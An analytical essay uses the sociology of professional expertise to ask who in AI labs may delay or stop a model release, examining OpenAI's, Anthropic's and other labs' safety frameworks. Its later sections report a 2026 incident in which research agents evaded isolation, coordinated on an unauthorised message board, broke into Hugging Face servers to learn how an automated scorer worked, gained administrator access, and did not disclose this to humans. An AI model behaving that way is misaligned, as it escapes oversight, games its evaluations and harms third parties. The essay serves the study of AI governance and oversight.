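# Whose expertise counts when an AI lab decides to slow down

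## Expertise, authority and professional jurisdiction

Companies that build advanced AI models sometimes slow down for safety. They hold back a finished model, offer it only to selected customers, or stop training a new one, usually because an employee thinks continuing would be dangerous. Several kinds of specialist claim a say in these decisions, and they often disagree about whose judgment should prevail.

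In a typical dispute, a lab is about to release a model when a tester reports that the model helped a simulated attacker break into a computer network, and calls it unsafe. A policy lead reads the same report and concludes that a release would break the company's published rules. The chief executive listens to both, decides that the filters around the model are good enough, and releases it. The three cannot all have final authority over the release, and each has judged a different question. The tester assessed what the model can do, the policy lead considered what the company had promised, and the executive decided what risk was worth taking.

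"Slowdown" can mean any deliberate delay for safety, but different slowdowns call for different knowledge. When a lab holds a release or restricts access to it, testers can examine the finished model. When a lab pauses a training run, staff must guess from partial versions what the final model will do. No lab can slow the whole industry alone, and knowledge of rivals, law and diplomacy may matter more there than any test result.

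### The claimants

The obvious people to ask are researchers, who do different kinds of work. Capabilities researchers make models more able, while safety researchers test, align and monitor them. Both can read an evaluation, and they may have the same degrees and use the same tools, but a capabilities researcher succeeds when the model ships, while a safety researcher may succeed by stopping it. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey of people who research safe and ethical AI, puts model training, evaluation, alignment and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) in a single "technical" category. Anyone who proposes letting researchers decide has to specify which researchers they mean.

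The same survey also has categories for normative, sociotechnical and governance research. Policy specialists mostly come from these fields. They are philosophers, social scientists, lawyers and economists who write a lab's usage policies and help write its safety framework, a published set of rules that links dangerous abilities to required safeguards. Executives claim the right to decide on a slowdown because they run the company and answer for its survival. Boards, outside evaluators and governments claim it too, arguing that everyone on the payroll has a stake in the outcome.

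Technical and non-technical specialists tend to read different literatures. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped the research networks of AI safety and AI ethics and found 83.1 percent homophily, meaning that the large majority of links were within each field. Removing even a few of the handful of authors and papers that connected the fields sharply increased the separation. The figure is only a rough guide to a lab's release meeting, because a lab's policy staff are not academic ethicists, but the tester and the policy lead may well arrive having read little in common.

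### Abbott's account of professional work

Sociologists who study this sort of rivalry usually start from Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988). Abbott treated occupations as competitors within one system, where a gain for one is often a loss for another, whereas earlier accounts had described each occupation professionalising on its own through a series of stages. Occupations compete for jurisdiction, the recognised claim to define and handle a kind of problem. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* (Jappe, Pithan and Heinze, 2018) cites Abbott's example of psychiatrists, who moved into criminal law by claiming to know more than lawyers about personal responsibility, the idea on which the classification of crimes rests.

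Abbott divided professional work into three acts: diagnosis, which classifies a problem; inference, which is the reasoning from diagnosis to treatment when the connection is not obvious; and treatment, which acts on the problem. According to *Muscling in and Making Space*, a study of surgical care for older people, an occupation's claim to jurisdiction typically rests on specialised knowledge that equips its members to do all three.

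In a hypothetical test, a model working on a simulated company network copies a password file that its task did not require. Diagnosis means deciding whether this reflects a misread instruction, a flaw in the test, or a tendency to seek access that nobody granted. Inference means judging from this one artificial network how often the model would do this in real use, whether monitoring would catch it, and whether a determined user could bring it out on purpose. Treatment is whatever the lab then does, such as retraining the model, adding a filter, limiting access, holding the release, or releasing the model anyway.

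A doctor commonly handles diagnosis, inference and treatment for the same patient, whereas a lab tends to divide them. The tester diagnoses. The safety framework supplies part of the inference in advance by setting capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which its rules require stronger safeguards or a halt. An executive then chooses the treatment. Whoever controls the diagnosis can still steer what follows, since a problem labeled a "bug" goes to the engineers for a patch, while one labeled "misalignment" may delay the launch. In their introduction to *Expertise In and Around Organizations*, Huising, Elmholdt and Mäkinen (2026) reread Abbott's theory and stress that he located jurisdiction in this control over how people define problems in their daily work.

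### Winning and sharing a jurisdiction

Occupations make their claims in three arenas: the law, public opinion and the workplace. For AI safety, a legal claim would be a statute requiring a qualified evaluator to sign off on any model before it goes on sale. Open letters and press interviews are claims on public opinion. The workplace claim is less visible and depends on who is invited to the release meeting and whose objection delays a launch. The arenas affect one another. Abbott argued that professions in the United States first build public support and then turn it into legal protection.

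Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues (2011), in *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries*, used Abbott's theory to study how nurses gained the power to prescribe, which had traditionally belonged to doctors. They reviewed 124 publications and found seven countries where nurses could already prescribe. Few such contests end with one side in sole control. Besides full jurisdiction, Abbott listed five limited settlements, each with a plausible counterpart in an AI lab.

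| Settlement | Who controls what | A possible version for model releases |
|---|---|---|
| Full | One occupation controls the task | Safety researchers alone decide whether a model ships |
| Subordinate | A dominant occupation directs another's work | Testers run the evaluations that their superiors order, and report upward |
| Divided | Two occupations hold separate, interdependent parts as equals | Researchers certify what the model can do, policy specialists certify the safeguards, and a release needs both |
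| Intellectual | One occupation controls the knowledge and lets others practise | Safety researchers design the tests and thresholds, and product engineers apply them |
| Advisory | One occupation may interpret or partly modify what another does | A policy lead comments on the launch plan before the chief executive decides |
| By clientele | Occupations serve different clients | One team clears models for the public, another for government customers |

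Under a "patient group direction", a team of doctors, nurses and pharmacists writes instructions for giving a named drug in a defined situation, and a nurse supplies it strictly within those terms. Kroezen and colleagues place intellectual jurisdiction with the team, although the nurse does the work. Similarly, the people who draft a safety framework's thresholds shape decisions at meetings they may never attend. Some nurses may change only the timing or dose of a drug that a doctor has already chosen, and the review does not count this as prescribing. A safety team is in much the same position if it may tune a model's filters but executives have already fixed the launch date.

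The review also suggests that nurses won wider prescribing rights where the pressure for change came from a search for efficiency. A nurse who prescribes saves a doctor's time. The same pressure is likely to work against safety researchers whose testing holds up a release, because the delay costs the company money.

Abbott's theory has limits as a guide. Schönfelder and Nilsen (2016), in *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix*, complain that his concept of jurisdiction lacks testable parameters. *The system of professions* (2019), a review of Abbott's book for librarians and other information workers, finds that the theory can help predict where contests will occur but not who will win them, because it has no formula for weighing its many variables. The theory also fits executives poorly. A chief executive's power over a release comes from running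 the firm that employs the other people involved in the decision, not from an occupation of chief executives having won jurisdiction over AI risk.

### Expertise without authority

The chief executive's position shows that knowing about a danger is separate from having power over it. Schönfelder and Nilsen express this distinction as two questions, "who does what" and "who says you have to". They note that Sweden and Germany have almost the same number of nurses per doctor (2.9 and 3.0), but Swedish nurses have a high degree of autonomy while German nurses work under doctors' authority. By the same reasoning, the size of a lab's safety team is a poor guide to whether it can stop anything.

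Recognition as an expert also doesn't always match ability. Huising and colleagues contrast virologists, whose vaccines work even though some people don't believe in them, with astrologers, whose forecasts fail even though some people believe them. Similarly, a tester who is right about a model may lose the argument to a persuasive executive who knows little about it.

In "For a Sociology of Expertise", a 2013 article on the rise in autism diagnoses, the Columbia University sociologist Gil Eyal separated experts, the people who hold a jurisdiction, from expertise, the network of people, tools, ideas and institutions that gets a task done. Parents, therapists and researchers together built modern knowledge of autism, with new treatments and new ways of assessing children, after the large institutions that had housed disabled children began to close. Seen this way, an AI tester's expertise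 depends on more than the tester's own knowledge. It also requires access to the model without its filters, computing power, scoring software and colleagues who can check a strange result. An executive who withholds any of these weakens that expertise without having to overrule anyone.

Harry Collins and Robert Evans focus more on individuals and hold that some people really do know more than others about a given subject. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, describes expertise as something people acquire by socialisation among those who already have it. By this definition, speaking a native language is as much a form of expertise as gravitational-wave physics. An *American Scientist* (2008) review of the pair's book *Rethinking Expertise* explains contributory expertise as enough skill and tacit knowledge to take full part in an activity. Interactional expertise is fluency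 in the specialists' language without the ability to do their work. People can gain it through long immersion, and it lets them follow a technical argument and notice a weak step.

Under this scheme, a safety researcher who builds evaluations has contributory expertise in testing models. A policy lead who has spent years among such researchers may have interactional expertise in it. Many will have something less, which *Developing a theoretical scaffolding for interactional competence* calls "interactional competence". This is enough familiarity with a science to ask its practitioners questions that prompt ethical and social reflection as they work. The ranking depends on the subject. The policy lead may be the one with contributory expertise in drafting a rule that people can apply consistently, or in judging how a product hurts its users, while the tester is a well-informed outsider.

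Collins and Evans also wanted to separate expertise from political rights. People who will live with a technology may deserve a say in decisions about it even if they are not experts on it, and calling them experts confuses a right to be heard with a claim to knowledge. The distinction matters most for boards and governments, whose claim to a say need not depend on knowing more about models than the people who build them.

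### Advice, veto and stop authority

Some forms of authority over a slowdown are stronger than others. Advisory authority is the right to speak before someone else decides. Jappe and colleagues cite the clergy as an example, since they interpret the ultimate meaning of illnesses that doctors define. A chaplain's interpretation may matter greatly to a family, but it does not change the prescription.

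A veto is the power to block a decision, whatever others conclude. Kroezen and colleagues describe a British form of nurse prescribing in which a doctor and a nurse draw up a treatment plan together but cannot carry it out until the patient approves. The patient may know no pharmacology. A veto can rest on having to bear the consequences of a decision as well as on expertise.

Stop authority is the power to halt work without first getting permission. US construction rules give it to crane operators, who may stop and refuse to handle loads when they have a safety concern. The operator does not have to prove anything beforehand, but lifting resumes only after a qualified person determines that the work is safe.

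The powers to advise, veto and stop work place the burden of proof differently, which affects who prevails when the evidence is inconclusive. An adviser with a worrying but ambiguous test result has to persuade an executive who may well prefer to go ahead. With a veto, the same adviser can delay the release until the doubts are resolved. But a veto works only when there is a decision to block, and three weeks into a training run there may be no such decision. Stop authority can be used at any time, though it is also easier to misuse because one mistaken person can halt expensive work.

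### A weakly settled field

Safety researchers do not have the licence, recognised training or legally protected title that doctors and lawyers bring to such disputes. A lab can appoint anyone as head of safety, and a researcher who refuses to approve a model cannot reply, as a doctor might, that signing would put their licence at risk.

The field is young. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) described a nascent community with no independent conference. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) counts the field as a discipline in the loose sense of a recognisably cohesive community of researchers, but acknowledges that some readers reserve the word for subjects with their own academic departments.

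Sociologists have begun to study AI safety directly. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), a paper for the American Sociological Association's August meeting, combines three studies. The first examines how a selection of technical experiments makes speculative dangers tangible. The experimenters look for behavioural signatures, build small artificial worlds, run stress tests, and produce existence proofs, which show that a behaviour can occur. The second maps who collaborates with whom, and finds that people with hybrid credentials connect universities and companies. The third examines job advertisements, in which employers describe candidates for work whose content is still fundamentally uncertain. The paper concludes that AI safety is a "space between fields", a phrase Eyal used in 2012, where universities, firms, non-profits and governments trade people, money and prestige. On this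 view, the field's ambiguities are productive rather than signs of immaturity or deception.

That may be true of research and still make authority harder to claim. An existence proof shows that a model can deceive its user but not how often it will, and an executive who wants to ship will ask about frequency. Hybrid careers spread ideas but make it hard to tell whose standards a tester follows. Because the paper uses hand-picked samples of experiments and publications, it is better evidence of how the field works than of how common each practice is.

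In *Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues studied web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and found a community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It had grown out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Recruitment and research reinforced each other, and members who moved into companies, universities and policy organisations carried the community's ideas with them. Drawing on this study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) identifies a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, a policy influence out of proportion to the group's size, and a risk of intellectual monoculture. To address these problems, it proposes a code of research norms requiring verification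 and public documentation that outsiders could use to challenge a claim. Without such a code in force, an executive can more easily dismiss a tester's warning as the view of the tester's circle.

Experts in research evaluation could not agree on standards, and commercial firms ended up setting the working standards of research excellence. Jappe and colleagues traced the origins of 169 measures of citation impact introduced since 1972. Outsiders and peripheral organisations had proposed as many influential measures as central organisations had, which suggests that no community of specialists controlled what counted as competent work. Research managers still wanted numbers, and the firms that owned the citation databases supplied them. AI labs are in a stronger position to set standards than those firms were, because they own the models, employ many of the testers, and write the safety frameworks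 that define a dangerous result.

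## Who may stop a model under the labs' own rules

A safety framework also determines who decides whether a model is released. At most labs, specialists examine the model and make a recommendation, which an executive can accept or reject. OpenAI's rules show how much depends on who appoints the specialists and who sees their reports.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each ability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" generally needs strong safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them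 during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards are.

The first decision is whether the framework applies to a model. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and some agents that only its own staff use. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI, makes the final decision. The group also approves the threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm and which thresholds follow.

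Staff then run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The group reads the report and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a "deep dive", such as an attack on the model by human experts or a study in an outside laboratory. The decision does not depend on test scores alone, since the group may also weigh how sound the tests were.

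If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the risk that remains. The group may recommend release, ask for more evidence, or conclude that the safeguards are inadequate and recommend changes. OpenAI expects the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk, which favours a small fix over a long delay.

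Appendix B of the framework gives the final decision to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee. That person decides whether to release the model and whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster" a launch by withholding its advice.

Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. A chief executive who dislikes a member's objections can therefore replace that member when the term ends. Appendix B calls for "a diversity of perspectives" but reserves no seats for safety researchers, so product managers and lawyers could meet the requirement.

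In Abbott's terms, the group controls the diagnosis and the chief executive chooses the treatment. The group's jurisdiction over releases is advisory. Over threat models and coverage it has something closer to intellectual jurisdiction, because it sets definitions that other people apply. The staff who run the tests are subordinate and report to a committee that decides what their results mean.

Nobody in this chain below the chief executive has the authority to stop a model. If a severe risk develops suddenly, the group can fast-track a report, but its chair must still coordinate any immediate response with leadership. Testers can't halt a training run, but like other employees they can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation. They can also report a suspected breach of the framework through OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, and the company promises to investigate.

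### The board committee's veto

The board's Safety and Security Committee ranks above the chief executive. Under Appendix B, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body that can also, along with the full board, delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Its chair, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members named at the time were the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, a retired army general and a former general counsel of Sony.

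The committee's formal authority grew in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. Two state attorneys general had reviewed the change and obtained conditions. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) keeps the committee in the nonprofit and provides for a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee may require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release.

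The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power to halt releases and describes protections for the people who use that power. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

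An approval right is stronger than the power of reversal in Appendix B because the company needs the committee's consent before it acts, whereas a board that can only reverse a release must learn of a problem and act in time. How far the right extends depends on the contract. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the company has not published the contract's wording or explained which decisions count as "safety and security" issues. The memorandum explicitly mentions halting releases. It also refers to oversight of model development, so the right may extend to a training run.

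The committee has used its power. The coalition quotes Kolter's testimony in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" on two occasions and met no pushback, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. This is good evidence that the veto exists in practice, but Kolter did not give reasons for the delays in the quoted testimony, and the lack of pushback may mean that the committee has not yet asked the company for a major sacrifice.

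The committee also depends on the company for information. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the business. The nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them, but in September 2026 every member of that board except Kolter was also a director of the company and so helped to run the business they were supervising.

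Since then the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, has appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He will also be a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. Collins and Evans would credit him with contributory expertise in alignment, so at least one safety researcher now shares in a veto, which he does because he is a director.

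### Changes since the framework was written

Appendix B predates the 2025 restructuring and still describes the older, weaker arrangement. OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year and expected to update it before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The announcement still cited the existing framework.

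As a result, OpenAI had a model at its highest danger level and no published standard for the safeguards such a model needed. The Safety Advisory Group could offer only its own judgment of what was sufficient, and leadership was free to disagree. With a written standard, the group could have reported that the safeguards fell short of it.

OpenAI published further safeguards on 18 November, covering research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the company trains models without internet access, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, a separate mechanism cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI has therefore given software the authority to stop work, but only for one kind of event. The 35-second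 limit covers how fast a stop takes effect and doesn't determine who may order one.

OpenAI has also changed who oversees its safety teams. The Information reported that in March 2026 the chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on raising capital, supply chains and data centres. In July the chief research officer, Mark Chen, placed the safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, according to a *Wired* report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Chen argued that this would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside a research division has less leverage to delay a product than one that reports separately.

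The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff now handle these subjects separately, but the accounts differ on whether a single team still exists.

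The chief executive or a delegate still decides under Appendix B after these moves, but a tester's concern may now pass through a manager who also answers for research progress before it reaches them. The Safety Advisory Group offers a way around that manager because it receives the test reports directly, but it has had turnover too. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* identified Sandhini Agarwal as its chair at an earlier stage, and Agarwal left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The chair rotates, so Agarwal may have handed over the post before leaving.

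### A second framework, overseen by lawyers

In May 2026 OpenAI published another set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a European Union code of practice. It sets a much lower bar for serious harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The framework also covers harmful manipulation and the loss of human control over a model. It refers readers back to Appendix B for the details of who decides on a release. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

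The new framework gives OpenAI's lawyers a formal role in revising it. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership may propose changes. OpenAI's legal function oversees the process and determines which updates the framework needs. Material changes then go "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for compliance with the EU code. OpenAI must publish its reasons within 30 days of the update.

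This is an example, inside a company, of the legal arena that Abbott described. Once a statute requires a safety framework, lawyers can claim authority over it because they interpret statutes. Safety researchers can still propose a lower threshold or a stricter test, but a lawyer manages the process for deciding whether to change the text. The legal team has no decision right of its own over a particular release.

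The lawyers' role matters more because of the penalties. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI has attached this liability to the newer and weaker of its two frameworks. The newer framework lacks the Preparedness Framework's rule to halt development at the Critical threshold, makes outside testing optional, and mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to the public. Part of the objection may be unfair, since a company can reasonably keep a legal document narrower than its internal ambitions, but a law that fines companies for breaking their own promises does give them a reason to promise less.

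### Anthropic and the other labs

Under version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, staff compiled the evidence, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together determined whether a model had reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. If they chose to deploy, they had to share the decision and the underlying reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Trust is a body of outside trustees that can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Trust.

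Version 2 also made the officer responsible for handling reports of noncompliance, which staff could submit anonymously. Anthropic promised protection from retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about the officer's own conduct. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this text in Version 3 and withdrew its earlier commitment to pause.

The two-person decision in version 2 comes closest to Abbott's divided settlement between equals. The officer had a veto if they could block a release over the chief executive's objection, but was a senior adviser if the chief executive prevailed. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan knew the models well and had the standing to resist a launch, but was also one of the people responsible for making them more capable.

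The 2025 frameworks of other large developers placed the decision higher up the company or left unclear who would make it. At Google DeepMind, internal councils reviewed and approved the plan for responding to a model that had reached an alert threshold. At Meta, reviewers assessed the remaining risk, and a leadership team approved the release or asked for more work. Microsoft's executive officers, or their delegates, made the final decision on recommendations to deploy. xAI planned to assign "risk owners" to work on particular dangers, but this doesn't establish who can stop a launch.

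| Developer and rules | Who assesses or recommends | Who decides on release | Who may reverse or block | Nearest settlement for safety experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 framework and state agreements) | Staff test; the Safety Advisory Group recommends | Chief executive or delegate | Safety and Security Committee; board | Advisory |
| Anthropic (version 2, 2024) | Staff compile reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust see the decision before deployment | Divided, if the officer can block |
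| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff prepare a response plan | Internal councils | Unclear | Depends on who sits on the councils |
| Meta (2025) | Research, product and specialist reviewers | Leadership team | Unclear | Advisory |
| Microsoft (2025) | Staff document risks and recommend | Executive officers or delegates | Unclear | Advisory |
| xAI (2025) | Risk owners | Unclear | Unclear | Too vague to classify |

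### How the frameworks scored

The gaps in the table match what Stelling and colleagues found in December 2025. They rated the published frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The four groups of criteria covered risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance (who does what and who checks it). For each of the 780 scores, the researchers gave the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

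Overall scores ran from 34 percent for Anthropic down to 8 percent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, with a median of 18 percent. The median for governance was 20 percent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve. The ceiling for governance was 75 percent, the highest of the four groups and 55 points above the median, so companies could improve their governance a good deal by copying one another. The ceiling for analysing risks was only 39 percent, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do that well.

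Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on whether they had an executive in charge of risk, and the median score was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Abu Dhabi company G42 each scored 25 percent for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto.

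These scores measure what companies wrote down, so they don't show whether a lab follows its document or whether a lab with a thin one has a cautious chief executive. The researchers acknowledge this limit and the subjective judgment involved in scoring. One of them, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the proposal that supplied the benchmark, so a company could fairly dispute whether aviation and nuclear power are the right comparison. The scores also predate Anthropic's version 3 and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The scores are stronger evidence for the narrower point that an outsider reading these documents in 2025 usually could not tell who had the power to stop a model.

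### Overruled recommendations

None of these rules shows how often an executive has rejected a safety recommendation. That is the most informative number about an advisory body, because two committees with the same powers can differ greatly in how often executives follow their advice.

OpenAI has at least some of the records needed to produce it. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing its test results and its reasons for deploying the model, but not to telling the public whether its advisers disagreed. Appendix B also doesn't require leadership to tell the board's committee when it has overruled the group, though the committee can demand that information if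 it knows to ask.

Even if a published count showed that leadership had never overruled the group, the reason would be unclear. The chief executive might respect the group's advice, or its members, who serve one-year terms at the chief executive's discretion, might recommend only what they expect to be accepted. Kolter's two formal delays don't help to decide between these explanations, because they came from the committee with a veto rather than the advisory group.

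## OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026

OpenAI first paused parts of its AI development for safety reasons in the summer of 2026, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In July, agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test at OpenAI and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In August, tests suggested that Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Most of the record comes from OpenAI's own publications, which rarely name the person who made a decision.

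### Warnings before the breach

The earliest known warning came from two employees, who emailed top executives months before the breach to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI took no extra precautions afterwards. *The New York Times* saw the messages, and The Straits Times carried its report as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

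An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them, as 杨 reported in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same story. The emails are good evidence of what the executives said. The claim that nothing changed rests only on the employees' word, but OpenAI has since confirmed part of their complaint. It already had software that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on the evaluations that led to the breach.

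In May, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It had cut many of the agents off from one another and from the internet. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one agent left a note on an internal server asking for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became an unauthorised message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. Around that date "an internal team", which OpenAI does not identify further, noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using the board.

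The second sighting came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI runs it with some safeguards switched off to measure a model's full ability. The responders recognised that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required".

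A week later the agents' activity crashed the server. On 5 July responders found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement, which incidentally wiped the message board. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet and had started a new board.

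A team had seen the first board in May and responders had described it in June, but the leaders of the July response did not know about it or did not understand what it meant. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The company's technical report, published the same day, uses the milder "could have".

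Abbott's point about diagnosis helps explain the failure. The responders in July classified the problem as a compromised server, which called for a repair. If they had classified it as models cooperating against their restrictions, the natural response would have been to stop the models. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its safety or security categories and may need alignment, security and training specialists to work together. Nobody stopped the agents' behaviour in June, possibly because no group seems to have fought for jurisdiction over it.

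### The breach and the first shutdowns

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data.

On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's network led its security staff to the agents, which by then had also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. Investigators connected the two breaches on 20 July, and OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

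Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, later examined the agents' records over six days. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* describes their findings. The agents already knew how to work out the answers to ExploitGym. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check whether they had found the answers honestly. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about misconduct, and none did. Their inquiry did not cover what the agents had done with their access to OpenAI's own cluster.

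OpenAI's staff began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July, soon after they started to investigate the alert. By 23 July they had reported shutting down all work on the family of research models behind the breach, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the main model and those derived from it. A stray version from the same family turned up on 29 July. The responders evidently had a way to stop an evaluation, but colleagues who looked at the same evaluation on 27 June had seen no need to stop it.

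It is less clear who decided on the wider shutdowns. The response teams reported regularly to executives, and outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike advised them. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it was also briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee on the new controls and their effects. Employees told *The New York Times* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman, who had the final say under Appendix B, was not deeply involved.

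### Had the July models already reached Critical?

Several outside specialists thought that OpenAI should have classified a model as Critical in July. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

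Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, asked three critics whether the research model met the criteria for a Critical rating. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it appeared to. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought so too on "a plain reading", but acknowledged that the flaws the agents exploited might not cover all severity levels. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach fell short of Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating.

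Johnson's doubt applies only to the first test. The second does not mention severity, and agents that set out to pass an exam and ended up controlling another company's servers come close to meeting it. OpenAI could reply that the agents relied partly on passwords and access keys that people had carelessly left in public, or that Hugging Face was not a "hardened" target. The framework leaves both points open, so whoever interprets it has a good deal of power.

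A formal finding would have changed little for the research model, because OpenAI had stopped work on it by the day Nolan's article appeared. The finding might have mattered more for Astra. On 19 July, a different internal model from Astra's family had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems. It used material that earlier agents had left behind, so the episode is weak evidence of what the family could do unaided. OpenAI has consistently said that Astra took no part in the Hugging Face breach.

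### The Astra finding and the pause

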